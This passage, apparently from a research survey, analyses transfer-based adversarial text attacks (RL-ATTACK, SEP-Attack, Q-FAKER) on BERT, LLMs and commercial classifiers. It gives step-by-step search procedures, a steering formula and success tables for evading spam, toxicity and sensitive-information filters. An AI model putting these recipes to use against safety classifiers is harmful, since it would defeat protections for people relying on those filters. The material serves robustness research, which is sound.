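Chen, Zhang and colleagues' RL-ATTACK provides better evidence that policies transfer to new victim models than the label-only version of Learning to Attack does. RL-ATTACK's policy was trained against a safety classifier and still outperformed an untrained copy on text-generating models. The label-only version of Learning to Attack also starts from a policy trained on another victim, but it keeps training that policy on each sentence, so its success rate doesn't show how much the original policy contributed.

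### SEP-Attack and its four substitute models

An attacker can also aim for transfer without training a policy. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for texts that fool four substitute models, then submits ten of them to the victim model. To attack BERT, for example, it uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional network as substitutes.

The search tries to lower this score:

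δ = Σ wₙ × (pₙ(true label) − pₙ(most likely wrong label))

Here pₙ is the probability given by substitute n, and wₙ is that substitute's weight. Different weights lead the search to different texts. Suppose the differences in brackets are 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, so the text fools the last two substitutes but not the first two. With weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, δ is 0.43, and the search still has to work on the first substitute. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, δ is −0.31, and the text counts as a success.

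1. Draw many sets of weights at random and keep four that differ strongly from one another.
2. For each set, rank the words by deletion. Replace them with the synonyms that lower δ most, until more than 20% of the words have changed.
3. Put back original words, starting with those that matter least to the attack, until no more than 15% of the words differ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times for each set of weights, which gives 40 candidates.
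5. Swap a few of the changed words in each candidate for close synonyms. Keep the ten candidates for which δ stays lowest on average.

Step 3 makes up for errors in the ranking. TextFooler has no such step, so it can't undo a replacement that later proves unnecessary. Step 5 is meant to remove texts that depend on one exact wording, because these texts may fool the substitutes but not the victim.

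The table shows success rates against BERT. The searches in the last column query BERT itself.

| Texts | SEP-Attack, 10 tries | Best earlier transfer attack, 10 tries | Best search, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 70.2% | 38.0% | 63.1% |
| News topics | 58.8% | 22.4% | 40.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 42.7% | 45.9% |
| IMDB reviews | 99.1% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

SEP-Attack's lead is largest on long reviews, partly because 100 queries are too few for most searches to rank all the words. The 15% limit on replaced words also allows about 20 replacements in a typical Yelp review, but only three in a 20-word sentence.

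Ten tries at each text also help, as 50 did for StyleAdv, so these rates can't be compared with ReinforceBug's 46%, which appears to count each text once.

The weights and the final selection add little to the attack's success, so most of it must come from the rest of the search and the ten tries. With random weights, success against BERT fell from 58.8% to 57.3% on news and from 93.0% to 89.7% on Yelp. Without the selection step, it was 58.4% on news and 92.7% on Yelp. Liu and colleagues give the full attack's Yelp result as 99.1% in this comparison, but that is their IMDB figure and probably a copying mistake.

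SEP-Attack did worse against victims that differed more from the substitutes:

| Victim | News topics | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| BERT after adversarial training | 33.3% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |
| Google Cloud | – | 75.3% |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 64.1% |

Liu and colleagues don't mention separate training data for BERT and its substitutes, so these models probably all learned from the same texts. The language models and commercial services probably learned from different texts, which may explain part of the drop. But they also differ from the substitutes in design and size, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training data.

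On Google's service, SEP-Attack did much better than the best search, which reached 37.1% with 100 queries. On Alibaba's service, its lead was small. The Alibaba percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 correctly classified reviews, which would mean that SEP-Attack fooled the service on 59 and the best search on 55.

### Q-FAKER, which doesn't query the victim

SEP-Attack still uses the victim to find out which of its ten texts works. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) makes one text and submits it once. Its substitute is GPT-2, an early text-generating model, with one small classification layer added. This layer is trained on a different dataset from the victim's. For example, the victim may be a spam filter trained on the SpamAssassin emails, while the substitute's layer is trained on the Enron emails.

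Q-FAKER keeps the first half of the original text, and GPT-2 writes a new second half. Before each new token, the attack computes how GPT-2's internal values would have to change to make the substitute's classification more wrong. It moves them in that direction ten times. It then combines the next-token probabilities from before and after this steering:

p(token) ∝ p_plain(token)^0.03 × p_steered(token)^0.97

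The plain model is meant to keep the text fluent, but its influence is small. If two tokens are equally likely after steering and the plain model assigns one of them a probability 100 times lower than the other, that token's score is only 13% lower.

Na and colleagues compare the attack with CT-GAT, a generator trained on 1.5 million adversarial texts from other attacks. CT-GAT could make up to ten queries. The victims were BERT classifiers for spam and for sensitive company information:

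| Data | Average length | Q-FAKER, one attempt | CT-GAT, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 309 words | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Enron spam | 312 words | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 29 words | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| EDENCE (sensitive information) | 22 words | 54.6% | 4.1% |

Text length probably explains much of the difference between the tasks. Half of a 300-word spam email is usually enough to identify it as spam, but half of a 22-word sentence may not contain the sensitive part. In one of Na and colleagues' examples, two people who "were part of enrons office of the chairman" become "part of the same enrons group", which reveals less.

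If the sensitive detail disappears, the correct label may change too. Four human judges chose the right label for 84% of 50 original FAS texts and 82% of the altered versions, which is some evidence that the alterations preserved the labels.

The substitute model may contribute little to the attack's success. When Na and colleagues increased the weight of the steered model on toxic comments, the success rate rose only slightly. Most of the successes may come from just discarding half of each comment and letting GPT-2 continue the rest. Keeping less of the original comment raised the success rate further, but the output was much less similar to the original.

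Tests on four larger language models also raise doubt about whether Q-FAKER's rewrites of toxic posts are still toxic. The rewrites fooled LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma 2 at almost the same rate, between 42.5% and 43.9%. The original posts average 14 words, so an insult in the last seven is lost in the rewrite. Many of the rewrites may therefore no longer be toxic, in which case the models were right to label them non-toxic. This makes it harder to explain why only 8.8% of them fooled DeepSeek.

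Na and colleagues also tested example transfer from BERT to a convolutional network with different training data. The searches had unlimited queries to BERT:

| Texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Q-FAKER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 4.4% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Toxic posts | 37.0% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.9% | 17.7% | 23.5% |
| FAS | 6.8% | 33.8% | 64.6% |

TextFooler's adversarial texts rarely transferred on three of the four datasets. In Sabir and colleagues' tests, where all the networks were trained on the same data, TextFooler's texts transferred 36.8% of the time on average.

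### What decides whether an attack transfers

The difference between those two TextFooler results suggests that shared training data strongly affects transfer. If "great" appears almost only in positive reviews, every classifier trained on those reviews will probably rely on it too heavily. Models can also share weaknesses because they have similar designs or started from the same pre-trained model.

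Overfitting to one victim model makes attacks less likely to transfer. A search can find a wording that exploits a quirk of one victim, but a policy trained against that victim for many epochs can learn the quirk and use it in every text. Training against several victims at once should help. In Zogaj and colleagues' translation study, a policy trained on two systems did more damage to both than policies trained on either one alone.

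Invalid texts transfer especially well. If an attack turns "a great film" into "a dull film", every good classifier will change its prediction, and without a check on meaning this will be counted as a perfect transfer. Some of SEP-Attack's edits come close to this. In one IMDB review, it changed "good performances" to "adequate performances" and "engaging" to "implicate". Liu and colleagues report no human check of their texts, so some of their high transfer rates may reflect real changes in meaning.

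An experiment could separate these causes by splitting one dataset into two halves, A and B. The attacker trains a policy against a BERT classifier that learned from half A, then tests it on four other classifiers:

| New victim | Training texts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, new random seed | Half A | only chance in training |
| BERT | Half B | the training texts |
| Convolutional network | Half A | the design |
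| Convolutional network | Half B | both |

A sharp drop in attack success on the first new victim would mean that the policy had overfitted to one trained model. If success stayed high on the first new victim but fell on the second, the likely reason would be shared training texts.

The attacker would measure example transfer by submitting the finished texts to each new victim model, and then measure policy transfer by running the policy again on that model with a fixed number of queries. Comparing the results with those of an untrained copy of the policy, under the same edits and constraints, would show how much of the transfer came from training. A text should count only if the new victim classified the original correctly and people agree that the edits haven't changed the correct label.
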